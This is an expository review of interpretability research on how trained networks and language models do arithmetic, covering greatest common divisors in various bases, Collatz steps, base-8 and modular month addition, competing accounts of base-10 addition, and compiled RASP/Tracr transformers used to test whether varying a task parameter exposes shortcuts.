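The gap between bases 30 and 31 shrank from 25 divisors to 8, but the networks still didn't use a general method. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. It works in any base and treats 29 like any other divisor. With more small numbers in training, the base-2401 network still output 1 when the answer was 29. Charton describes the networks' method as a sieve, in which they learn to recognise the multiples of one prime after another.

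Networks could learn a new prime suddenly. One base-1000 network made no visible progress for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Then, within five epochs, its accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. Charton compares this to grokking, although the network had no fixed training set to memorise.

How often training examples repeat also affects the result. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, trained networks on about a billion examples in base 1000. Networks that saw new pairs throughout got 27 divisors right on average, while those that saw 25 million pairs about 42 times each got 62. A poor result in one base therefore doesn't show that networks can't learn the divisors they missed in that base.

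### Numbers written as remainders

Numbers can also be written without a base. In *Studying number theory with deep learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) wrote numbers up to 10 trillion as their remainders on division by the first 100 primes. The network had to decide whether each number was squarefree, meaning no square larger than 1 divides it. Lowry-Duda notes that networks given the number itself can slowly learn to recognize multiples of 4, 9, 25 and so on, which is enough for about 97% accuracy. These multiples are harder to recognize from the remainders, since a remainder of 0 on division by 2 doesn't show whether 4 divides the number. The network still reached 70.6% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for always answering "squarefree".

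One possible explanation was that the network reconstructed the number from its remainders, as the Chinese Remainder Theorem allows. Lowry-Duda tested this by training networks on tasks that would be easy once the number was reconstructed, such as deciding whether it was in the lower half of the range. The networks did no better than chance on that task.

A network that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 reached 70.1% accuracy. Odd numbers are squarefree 81% of the time, but even numbers only 41%, so answering "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones is right about 70.3% of the time. The network was using this statistical shortcut, which the notation makes easy to see.

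Some functions seem hard in either notation. One is the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree. For the others, it is 1 if the number of prime factors is even and −1 if it is odd. Lowry-Duda's networks could not predict whether a nonzero value was 1 or −1. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves that a standard kind of network without attention almost never predicts this function noticeably better than always answering 0, if the numbers are large enough and training is not impractically long. The proof covers inputs written as remainders or as digits in a prime base, but not transformers with learned embeddings.

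### The long Collatz step

In a Collatz sequence, the number after n is n/2 if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained networks to make several of these steps at once. Their long Collatz step starts with an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. For example, 13 becomes (3 × 13 + 1)/2 = 20, then 10, and finally 5.

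If the odd rule applies k times to a number n and k′ halvings follow, the answer is

((3/2)ᵏ(n + 1) − 1) / 2ᵏ′

For 13, k is 1 and k′ is 2, which gives (1.5 × 14 − 1)/4 = 5.

The calculation is difficult because its two loops have unknown lengths, k and k′, that vary from number to number. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits of n determine both lengths. The first length, k, is the number of 1s at the end of n in binary. For example, 13 is 1101 in binary, which ends in a single 1, so k is 1.

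The researchers trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers up to a trillion. Accuracy ranged from 99.7% in bases 24, 16 and 32 down to 25% in base 3. Every even base except 38 reached at least 88%, while most odd bases stayed below 80%.

So far this resembles the result for greatest common divisors, but here networks in different bases got mostly the same inputs right. Charton and Narayanan tested the networks for bases 15 and 17, which both had about 82% accuracy, on the same 100,000 numbers. Both networks were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955, so exactly one was right on the remaining 2,048. If their errors had been unrelated, exactly one would have been right on about 29,500.

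The inputs fall into classes defined by their binary endings. A network got nearly every number in a class right or nearly every one wrong, and the classes came in the same order in every base:

| Accuracy reached | Binary endings added | Loop lengths (k, k′) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 001 | (1, 1) |
| 37.5% | 1011 | (2, 1) |
| 56% | 1101, 00111 | (1, 2), (3, 1) |
| 72% | 00101, 10011, 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) |

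The base-3 network had learned only the first class, and the base-11 network only the first two. Since these networks never received binary digits, the classes must come from the loops in the calculation, not from the notation. For networks trained on greatest common divisors, by contrast, the divisors they got right changed with the prime factors of the base, which showed that the rule they had learned was tied to the notation.

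The base still affects how easily a network learns the classes. Since 24 is a multiple of 8, a number's last base-24 digit determines its last three binary digits, while its last base-10 digit determines only the last one. In an odd base, the network needs every digit just to tell whether a number is odd.

Charton and Narayanan say that learning is faster in even bases, but their experiments don't show that every base would eventually reach the same accuracy. Chance also affects the results, as accuracy in base 7 was 70% in the main experiment but 37% in a comparison run.

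Class frequency could also explain the shared order. A class with loop lengths k and k′ contains 1 in 2ᵏ⁺ᵏ′ of all odd numbers, so the classes the networks learned first were also the more common ones. Charton and Narayanan made long first loops more common in training, but accuracy in odd bases fell almost to zero, and accuracy in even bases did not improve overall. The odd-base networks learned too little for this experiment to show whether they would learn equally common classes in the same order.

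### Why errors can be more informative than accuracy

The base-27 network had 71% accuracy, which could mean that it got seven classes right and failed on the rest, or that it got 71% of every class right. Its errors show much more about what went wrong than its accuracy does.

A quarter of this network's answers were even, although the right answer is always odd. About three quarters of its errors were the right answer multiplied by a power of two. In these cases, the network had applied the odd rule the right number of times but stopped halving too soon. When k was 1, for example, it had learned to halve up to three times, and it stopped at three even when more halvings were needed. The base-11 network had learned to halve only once, which for 13 gives 10 instead of 5.

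If the first loop was longer than any a network had learned, the network usually used the longest one it had learned, followed by a single halving. Charton and Narayanan found that in over 90% of errors, the network did the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths. Answers can be in the billions, so random wrong answers would almost never be exact multiples of the right one. The errors therefore show that the networks had learned the arithmetic but not how many times to repeat it.

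The choice of base also affected the errors. In an even base, a network can make its answer odd by ending it with an odd digit. The base-26 network's errors were often close to a power of two times the right answer, but most of these differed from the exact multiple by 1, 13 or 169, which made them odd.

Charton's experiments on greatest common divisors show how misleading accuracy can be. When all divisors from 1 to 100 were equally common in training, a base-10 network's accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in one epoch and to 4% in the next, but the network still sorted pairs into nearly the same groups. It gave a single answer for all pairs whose greatest common divisor was not a multiple of 2 or 5, and that answer changed from 1 to 73 over those two epochs. Most random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so this change ruined the accuracy. With ordinary training data,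 1 is by far the most common right answer in this group, so training favors that answer.

### Do the networks convert numbers to binary?

The binary classes suggested that networks first convert their input to binary and then calculate. Networks would then do worse with odd bases because the conversion is harder. Charton and Narayanan tested this by training 108 networks only to convert numbers between bases, with 700 million examples.

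Only eight networks reached 98% accuracy. Six of them converted base 4 to base 2, 8 or 32, and two converted base 12 to base 24. The rest scored below 0.2%, except for a few that converted base 4 or 36 to base 24. No network that started from an odd base learned to convert, although odd-base networks had learned several binary classes in the Collatz task.

Charton and Narayanan conclude that the explanation is wrong. The experiment makes full conversion unlikely, but is weaker evidence against partial conversion. A network needs only the last three to six binary digits to recognise the classes in the table, whereas the networks in the experiment had to produce every digit of numbers up to a trillion.

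In another experiment, they trained networks to output only k and k′. This should have been easier than the full task, but odd-base networks always answered 1 and 1, which is right 25% of the time. Yet most odd-base networks trained on the full task had learned to distinguish several pairs of loop lengths. A network's failure to learn a step separately therefore doesn't show that it can't learn that step as part of a larger task.

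Charton and Narayanan say it remains a mystery how odd-base networks find the binary endings. Their rules predict most of the networks' answers, both right and wrong, but don't describe how the networks compute them.

### Predicting which bases are easy

Researchers proposed the explanations so far after seeing which bases did well. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) wrote down predictions before training on a single Collatz step, defined here as n/2 for even numbers and 3n + 1 for odd ones, without the extra halving.

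The predictions came from how carries move when n is multiplied by 3. In base 8, the digit 5 becomes 15 with no incoming carry and 16 with an incoming carry of 1. Since 15 contains one 8 and 16 contains two, the digit passes on a carry of 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. A run of such digits lets the last digit of the number affect the first digit of the answer. In base 6, the digit 5 becomes 15, 16 or 17, and all three pass on a carry of 2. In any base divisible by 3, the carry a digit passes on never depends on the carry it receives, so each digit of the answer depends on only two neighbouring input digits. Gomezjurado Gonzalez therefore predicted that networks would need fewer training numbers in these bases.

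Input length predicted something different, because numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8. The results supported the prediction from carries. To test it further, Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3n + 1 with 5n + 1, which should make bases divisible by 5 the easy ones. The table gives the approximate number of training numbers needed for 90% accuracy on unseen numbers, averaged over two networks:

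| Base | 3n + 1 | 5n + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 410 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 6,200 | 10,800 |
| 10 | not tested | 470 |
| 12 | 1,700 | 7,900 |
| 16 | 5,500 | 7,600 |
| 20 | not tested | 2,000 |

Base 6 went from the easiest base to one of the hardest, so its earlier advantage came from how well it suits multiplication by 3. Base 16 was among the best bases for the long Collatz step, where a number's last binary digits matter, but it had no such advantage on this task.

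Networks reached almost perfect accuracy in every base tested when given enough training numbers, so here the base changed how much data they needed rather than what they could learn. In bases 8 and 16, just below the 90% threshold, accuracy on odd numbers fell as the longest run of digits that can relay a carry grew, which is where the carry explanation implies errors should occur.

The explanation treats bases 6 and 12 alike for 3n + 1, so it doesn't account for why base 12 needed about four times as many training numbers. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that bases with more digit symbols needed more data in such cases, and left this as a hypothesis for later experiments.

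## Do language models calculate in the base or cycle they are asked for?

Each network in the last section worked in a single base. A language model uses the same weights for every request, whether a user asks it to add in base 8 or to name the month six months after August. The prompt sets the task parameter, which is the base or the length of the cycle. A model with a general method would calculate in the requested base or cycle. But most numbers in ordinary text are in base 10, so a model trained on that text might do every sum in base 10 and convert the result afterwards.

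Both procedures give the right answer when every step works. To tell them apart, researchers have to study the errors or look inside the model.

### Addition in unfamiliar bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four language models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. A model might fail such a test simply because it overlooks the instruction about the base. They therefore also asked for the number that follows a given one. In base 9, for example, the number after 18 is 20. GPT-4 was the strongest of the four:

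| GPT-4's accuracy | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the next number | 98% | 90% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Adding, not told to reason in steps | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Adding, told to reason in steps | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| The same, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

All four models in the table date from the first half of 2023, and far stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores don't show how well current models handle unusual bases. The test is still a good example of how to vary a task parameter and of how hard the results are to interpret.

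GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these bases probably appear more often in training text. Column addition works the same way in every base except for the total at which a column carries, so a model that used it as a general method would probably not do better in the bases that programmers use.

GPT-4 may still have had such a method despite its low scores. A single worked example raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60.2% to 97.3%, which suggests it could already do most of these sums but didn't do so reliably when asked. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the bases differ slightly in difficulty. Base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, and sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

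With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy was 83.4% in base 10, 24.0% in base 8 and between 9% and 15% in the other bases. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorisation. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so stored answers can hardly explain most of that 83.4%. More practice with the base-10 procedure would also produce the slower decline.

### A mechanism that adds one

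The companies behind those four models didn't release the weights, so outside researchers couldn't check what they were computing. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied open models instead and began with a simpler change to addition. Their prompts contained examples with answers that were one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new problem such as 3 + 3. A model that follows the pattern answers 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples.

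They then traced the extra one through Gemma-2 9B, an open model from 2024 with 42 layers. Activation patching between ordinary and off-by-one sums pointed to three groups of attention heads:

- At each answer in the examples, eight heads attend to earlier tokens, mainly the equals sign just before the answer. Ye and colleagues think that the model has already computed the ordinary sum there, and that these heads register the mismatch between, say, 2 and the 3 in the prompt.
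- At the final equals sign, six "function induction heads" attend to the example answers, pick up the mismatch and apply it to the new sum.
- Four heads in the last two layers help to settle the output, though their exact role is unclear.

Replacing the outputs of the six function induction heads with their outputs from an ordinary sum reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%. The model then gave the ordinary answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect.

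Several heads share the work of adding one. If the ordinary answer is x, one head raises the score of x + 1, another lowers x − 1, another raises every digit above x, and another lowers x itself. When Ye and colleagues added the outputs of these heads and three weaker ones to a prompt in which the model only had to repeat a number, the combined effect favoured the next number up.

They also tried to produce this ability in small transformers trained from scratch. They trained the networks on ordinary sums and on sums that were two too high, then tested them on sums that were one too high. Accuracy was 76% on this unseen offset but only 16% and 11% on the two trained ones. The networks had apparently averaged the two tasks instead of working out from the examples which one applied, so their success on the unseen offset was a sign that they had not learned the rule.

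### Base 8 as corrected base 10

In Gemma-2, the six heads that add one also contribute to other tasks, such as shifting letters along the alphabet. More surprisingly, they contribute to base-8 addition, which isn't a simple shift. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model first adds the digits as if they were in base 10 and then corrects the result.

For 25 + 16, the units sum to 11. In base 10, this leaves 1 and carries one, which gives 41. In base 8, a carry removes only 8 from the column, so it leaves 3 and the answer is 43. Adding 2 to the units digit of the base-10 answer therefore gives the base-8 answer.

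For 13 + 35, the units digits sum to 8. In base 10, the units digit of the answer is 8 and nothing carries, which gives 48. In base 8, the units digit is 0 and a one carries, which gives 50, so both digits differ from the base-10 answer.

If the units sum to 7 or less, as in 60 + 16 = 76, the base-10 answer is already correct. Ye and colleagues wrote these three cases down as a possible procedure and tested the model on 100 sums of each kind. Each prompt contained 32 worked examples:

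| Units sum to | Correction needed | Correct answers | Base-10 answer left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | none | 93 | 93 |
| 8 or 9 | both digits | 16 | 68 |
| 10 or more | units digit only | 14 | 83 |

When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the six heads with those from a base-10 prompt, the model gave the base-10 answer to all 300 base-8 sums. This fits the idea that the heads correct an answer the model has already computed in base 10. But the replacement outputs came from a run on base-10 sums, so they might have made the model use base 10 rather than just removing the correction. For off-by-one addition, they ruled this out by setting the outputs to zero or to an average, which gave the same result. They report no such control for base 8.

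The errors support the idea too. Gemma-2 writes each digit as a separate token, so it has to make the two corrections in the second case separately. In 16 of those 100 sums it corrected the eights digit but not the units digit, an error that would turn 13 + 35 into 58. We wouldn't expect a model that carried at 8 throughout to write an 8, because base 8 doesn't have that digit.

Most of this would not have shown up in overall accuracy. There are 1,176 pairs of two-digit base-8 numbers whose sum also has two digits, and 64% of them need no correction. On a random sample of these sums, a model that ignored the base would score 64%, and Gemma-2, at the rates in the table, would score 65%.

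The proposed procedure also never corrects for a carry out of the eights place. The experiment doesn't test this limit, because all the sums had two-digit answers. For 45 + 46, the base-10 answer is 91 and the procedure changes it to 93, but the correct base-8 answer is 113, because the eights column needs its own correction of 2, worth 20 in the written answer. Ye and colleagues mention earlier evidence that models may treat base-8 addition as adding 22 to the base-10 sum, which is right only when both columns carry. Even if Gemma-2 had followed the three-case procedure perfectly, it would not have had a general method for base 8.

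### Months, weekdays and hours

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues studied a similar question in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), using Llama-3.1-8B, another open model from 2024. They asked the model which month, weekday or hour comes a given number of steps after another, which is addition modulo 12, 7 or 24. The number of steps ranged up to twice the length of the cycle.

Researchers had good reason to expect the model to rotate around each cycle. Engels and colleagues had found that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, and small networks trained on modular addition use angles. To find the month six months after August, the model could place August on a circle of twelve months and move half a turn.

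The pattern of errors already counted against this. If January is 1 and August is 8, six months after August has a sum of 14, which has to wrap round to 2, or February. The model was much less accurate when the sum had to wrap round:

| | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum within one cycle | 100% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Sum beyond one cycle | 55.0% | 64.9% | 60.6% |

On a circle, adding four months to November takes the same rotation as adding four months to January, so rotation would not explain why one is harder than the other.

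Feucht and colleagues then looked for where the model combines the two inputs. They searched the activations for a set of at most 16 directions that would control one quantity. Copying the values along the right directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should change only the starting month and produce December. At the last token, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately until just before the MLP in layer 18. After that MLP, they could change the answer as a whole but could no longer reliably change either input separately. The model combined the inputs at the same layer for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

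Months and weekdays formed circles at the token that named the starting month or day. But at the last token, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

#### Exchanging sums between tasks

If the model computes 14 as an intermediate step in getting from August to February, that value should also be usable in an ordinary sum. Feucht and colleagues tested this in both directions at layer 18.

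The researchers first copied the relevant activations from 6 + 8 into a prompt about months, where the answer should then be February. For months, these transfers gave the expected answer about as often as the model answers similar questions correctly on its own. The transfers worked at least 40% of the time for each of the three cycles.

Feucht and colleagues then copied activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, expecting the model to answer 14. In over 60% of such cases, the model gave either the expected number or one exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. They suggest that the extra hundred appears because sums of months are always small, so the model never has to represent the hundreds.

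The most informative cases were questions with the same answer but different sums. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so if the model rotated around a circle of twelve, both would end at the same point. But when Feucht and colleagues copied the model's representations of the two sums into ordinary addition problems, the model produced different numbers.

The transfers also show that many of the errors arise after the addition, when the model converts the sum into a month. For month questions that the model gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October" (where the correct sum is 30), transferring its activations into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63% of attempts.

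#### Features and neurons

Feucht and colleagues next trained probes on ordinary sums to recover waves of every whole-number period from 1 to 150. They reliably found six periods that all suit base 10: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, a wave with period 10 has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these waves for months, weekdays and hours by changing the waves directly. For example, the sum for four months after March is 7, so setting the waves to the values for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Changes of this kind had the expected effect on all three cycles. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times their natural strength, so other parts of the network probably also carry information about the sum.

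They traced much of the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the units in its MLP. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the other neurons in that MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86%. Every neuron that met their criterion for a cyclic task was among the 28, except for one in the hours task.

Each neuron follows a wave with one of the six periods. One neuron with period 10 responds to seven months after June, seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00. The sums are 13, 13 and 33, which all end in 3, while the answers (January, 13:00 and 09:00) have little in common as positions in a cycle.

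### Why compare several cycles?

A wave is useful for rotating round a cycle only if it repeats a whole number of times in one turn. The waves should therefore change from task to task with the length of the cycle if the model rotates, and stay the same if it adds in base 10.

| Period of the wave | Repeats in 7 | Repeats in 12 | Repeats in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
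| 10 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A wave with period 2 fits both months and hours, so finding it there would not distinguish the two explanations. Waves with periods 5 and 10 fit none of the three cycles. A made-up calendar with ten months would not have worked for this test, because all three waves would fit it.

Months alone would have given some evidence against rotation. But people often write months as numbers, so the model might have added in base 10 for months and rotated for other cycles. Hours alone are an even weaker test, since they appeared as numbers in the prompts. The evidence is much stronger because the model kept using the same periods and largely the same neurons when the cycle changed from 12 to 7 to 24.

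Weekdays should have been the best test because people rarely number them, but their results were the messiest. When Feucht and colleagues transferred weekday sums into ordinary addition, the numbers came out four too high if Monday counted as 1. Treating Monday as 5 fixed this, but changing the waves worked best with Saturday as 0. The shared neurons still matter for weekdays, so the model evidently adds something in base 10, but Feucht and colleagues don't claim to understand how it numbers the days.

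Llama-3.1-8B was also bad at explicit modular addition, doing worse on questions like "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?" than on equivalent questions about months. So it had some way of converting a sum into a month, but didn't apply it reliably when the prompt named the modulus. Feucht and colleagues left the conversion step for later work, and studied only this model and only questions about moving forward in time.

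### How do language models add in base 10?

Saying that a language model adds in base 10 first doesn't explain how it adds, and researchers disagree about that. In one account, models still use rotation, but on circles that suit base 10. In another, they use a collection of simple rules, and in a third, they calculate each digit separately.

#### Rotation on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that the models represent a number a with nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because it combines circles with a straight line. For example, 27 and 37 are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the circle with period 100 and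 along the line.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes three stages of addition in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into scores for the possible answers. The paper identifies this process with the Clock algorithm from small modular-addition networks.

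The helix itself has the best evidence. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for the first number with values calculated from the helix, which raised the score of the matching answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. Nine directions chosen by a standard compression method raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result isn't just due to having nine adjustable values.

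The evidence that the model rotates the helices is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but could not isolate this step. The later layers read the sum as a helix, so any method of addition would have to produce one. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be only one of several methods that a model combines.

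#### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion. They measured how individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama-3 models affect addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

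Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the two numbers or the result. Each slightly raises the score of the right answer, 158, and together they give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics and argue that it is neither memorisation nor a single general algorithm.

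Of the most important neurons, 91% matched at least one type of heuristic. A match required an overlap of more than 60% between the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly and those the heuristic should cover, so some neurons may fit their assigned heuristic only loosely.

A simple description of every neuron also doesn't rule out an algorithm at a higher level. In small modular-addition networks, each unit responds to a crude pattern, but the errors largely cancel when many units combine. Feucht and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where one neuron responds when the sum is odd and another when it is even. Setting both to zero shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. Either neuron looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but together they give the sum's position on a circle with period 2. Other neurons give its position on circles with longer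 periods.

The two accounts therefore agree on much of the evidence but differ on whether the important neurons form a system. The helix account implies that these neurons follow waves with a few shared periods over the whole range of numbers. A bag of heuristics could also include unrelated rules that each cover a small range.

#### Separate digits

The third account is closest to addition on paper, with a calculation for each digit and a carry between them. Its clearest support comes from Quirke and colleagues, who traced the carries in small networks trained only on arithmetic. For language models, the main evidence is the errors that Baeumel and colleagues found in Mistral and Gemma when a column summed to 9. Levy and Geva also found representations of base-10 digits inside language models, but Kantamneni and Tegmark, who cite this work, see only limited evidence that models use those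 representations.

How a model splits numbers into tokens affects which account is plausible. Llama-3 writes up to three digits as one token, so it can represent such a number on a single helix. Gemma-2 writes each digit as a separate token and needs some way of combining them. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models that do this can't use the same method unchanged. Llama-3 also has to pass carries between tokens when numbers have more than three digits, so a single model could use both carries and a helix within each token.

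### Changes that would separate the accounts

Testing models on larger numbers would help distinguish a helix from a bag of heuristics. A neuron that follows a wave with period 100 and responds to results between 150 and 180 should also respond between 250 and 280 and between 350 and 380, whereas a neuron with a rule for one range should respond only in that range. The errors should also differ. If a model gets the position along the line wrong but the positions on the circles right, its answers should be off by exact multiples of 100. If it lacks a rule for some range, its errors should cluster in that range.

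Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix only on sums of numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the representation of numbers breaks sharply at 100 along its main direction, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. Testing sums such as 130 + 45 would show whether the model still uses the same helix and the same MLPs to add.

Comparing sums with the same total but different carries would test whether a model calculates each digit separately. Both 23 + 35 and 29 + 29 equal 58, but only the second has a carry. If the model uses a helix to represent the total, it should treat the two sums alike once it has built the helix for 58. If it calculates the digits separately, 29 + 29 should depend on a component that transmits the carry, and removing that component should change the answer to 48 without affecting 23 + 35.

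Changing the cycle again would help less in deciding between a helix, a set of heuristics and a digit calculation, because all three can produce a base-10 sum for a later layer to convert into a month or a weekday.

Changing the base would be more useful if researchers combined it with the transfers that Feucht and colleagues used. If a model correctly answers 43 for 25 + 16 in base 8, researchers could copy its intermediate sum into an ordinary addition prompt. An output of 41 would mean that the model had added the numbers as if they were in base 10 and still had to correct the result. An output of 35 would mean that it had added the actual quantities, since 25 and 16 in base 8 are 21 and 14 in base 10. An output of 43 would mean that it had carried in base 8.

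## What can be learned from networks built from a known program?

Researchers disagree about how language models add, and even about how small networks combine angles. Nobody can look up the algorithm that a trained network uses. One way around this is to build a compiled transformer, whose weights are generated from a written program, so its algorithm is known in advance. Researchers can then check whether their methods, including varying a task parameter, give the right answer.

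### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a small programming language called RASP, whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, which count from 0. For "hey", these are h, e, y and 0, 1, 2. The program builds new sequences of the same length from three basic operations:

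- An element-wise operation does the same calculation at every position separately. For example, adding 1 to the positions of "hey" gives 1, 2, 3. In a transformer, this is a job for an MLP.
- Select marks, for each position, which positions it should read from. This corresponds to the pattern of attention.
- Aggregate averages the values at the marked positions, or simply copies the value if only one is marked. Together, select and aggregate do the work of an attention head.

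These operations are enough to find the length of the input. Every position selects all positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. With four letters the average is 1/4, and an element-wise operation turns this into 4.

A RASP program can't loop longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The program therefore shows how many layers are enough for a task. Reversing a string takes two layers, one to find the length and one to move the letters. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers to reverse strings of up to 100 tokens. The two-layer models averaged 99.9% accuracy, and the one-layer models averaged 23.1%.

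They also compared the attention patterns of a trained two-layer network with those of the program. Judging by eye, the second-layer head matched the program perfectly. The first-layer head mostly attended to the last position instead of averaging over all positions. The last position also determines the length, so the network may have learned the general procedure with a different first step.

The RASP program for sorting needs two layers, but one-layer networks reached 99.0%. Weiss and colleagues think these networks took advantage of the limited alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurred. The network's method may therefore depend on the size of the alphabet, which is a task parameter.

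*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a restricted version of the language, RASP-L, to study performance on longer inputs.

### From program to weights

Weiss and colleagues showed how a program maps onto layers but did not generate the weights. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote a compiler that generates them. Their main example program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For "xacx", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position.

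Tracr turns a program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each node could produce. The list is finite because the user has to specify a vocabulary and a maximum input length.
3. It translates each node into a piece of a transformer, using hand-designed MLP and attention blocks. There is no training.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
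5. It gives every quantity its own dimensions in the residual stream, which nothing else may use.
6. It merges the pieces into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

The compiled network for the "x" program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fraction.

The second step fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length, so changing either requires compiling the program again. One program therefore yields a family of networks, much as each modulus in the earlier experiments needed its own network. However, a single network can accept inputs of any length up to the maximum. An example in DeepMind's Tracr documentation compiles the reversal program for the symbols 1, 2 and 3 and a maximum length of five, then runs it on 1, 2, 3 and gets 3, 2, 1.

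### Reversal with a planted shortcut

The general reversal program finds the length n, and each position i then reads the letter at position n − 1 − i. A second program never finds the length, and each position i always reads the letter at position 4 − i.

With five letters, n − 1 is 4, so the two programs read the same positions and agree on every possible input. At other lengths they differ:

| Input | General program | Shortcut |
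|---|---|---|
| abc | cba | ––c |
| abcd | dcba | –dcb |
| abcde | edcba | edcba |
| abcdef | fedcba | edcba– |

A dash means the shortcut points to a position that doesn't exist, so the program fills in a default value. For "abcd", the shortcut points to position 4 for the first place, but the last letter is at position 3.

The shortcut never gets a whole answer right at any other length, since at least one place is always empty. Accuracy on single letters would be less clear, because with a three-symbol vocabulary a letter from the wrong position is still correct a third of the time. The shortcut therefore gets about 25% of places right on random four-letter inputs, where one place is empty. The errors are more informative. With four letters, the output is the correct answer shifted one place to the right, and with six it is shifted one place to the left. Together, these shifts show that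 the program treats every input as if it had five letters.

#### What an explanation fitted at length five would miss

A researcher who used only five-letter inputs could draw the wrong conclusion even with careful interventions. Suppose the researcher patches activations from a run on "vwxyz" into a run on "abcde" in the general network. One attention head helps to find the length, but the length is five in both runs, so patching that head changes nothing. The head therefore looks irrelevant, and a search for the smallest circuit would leave it out.

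The remaining head moves the letter at position 4 − i to position i. Every patching experiment at length five supports this description for both networks, although it is accurate for the shortcut network and incomplete for the general one.

Patching from a six-letter run would expose the missing part. Each position would receive a length of 6 and read position 5 − i, so the output for "abcde" would change from "edcba" to "–edcb". The shortcut network has no component that could produce this effect. Blanking the length head should also expose the missing part, since the network can't reverse anything without a length.

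### Measuring how well the test works

Researchers could use pairs of this kind to measure how often changing a task parameter exposes a shortcut. They would write many pairs of programs that agree at one value of the parameter and differ at others, compile each program into a network, and give the networks to someone who hasn't seen the code. That person would change the parameter and say which networks are general. The results would give the share of shortcuts that the test misses and the share of general programs that it wrongly rejects. Researchers can't calculate either error rate for ordinary trained networks unless they already know which ones use shortcuts.

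If researchers compiled both reversal programs with a maximum length of five letters, neither network could represent a sixth position. The general network would then also fail on "abcdef", and the tester might reject it for a reason unrelated to its algorithm.

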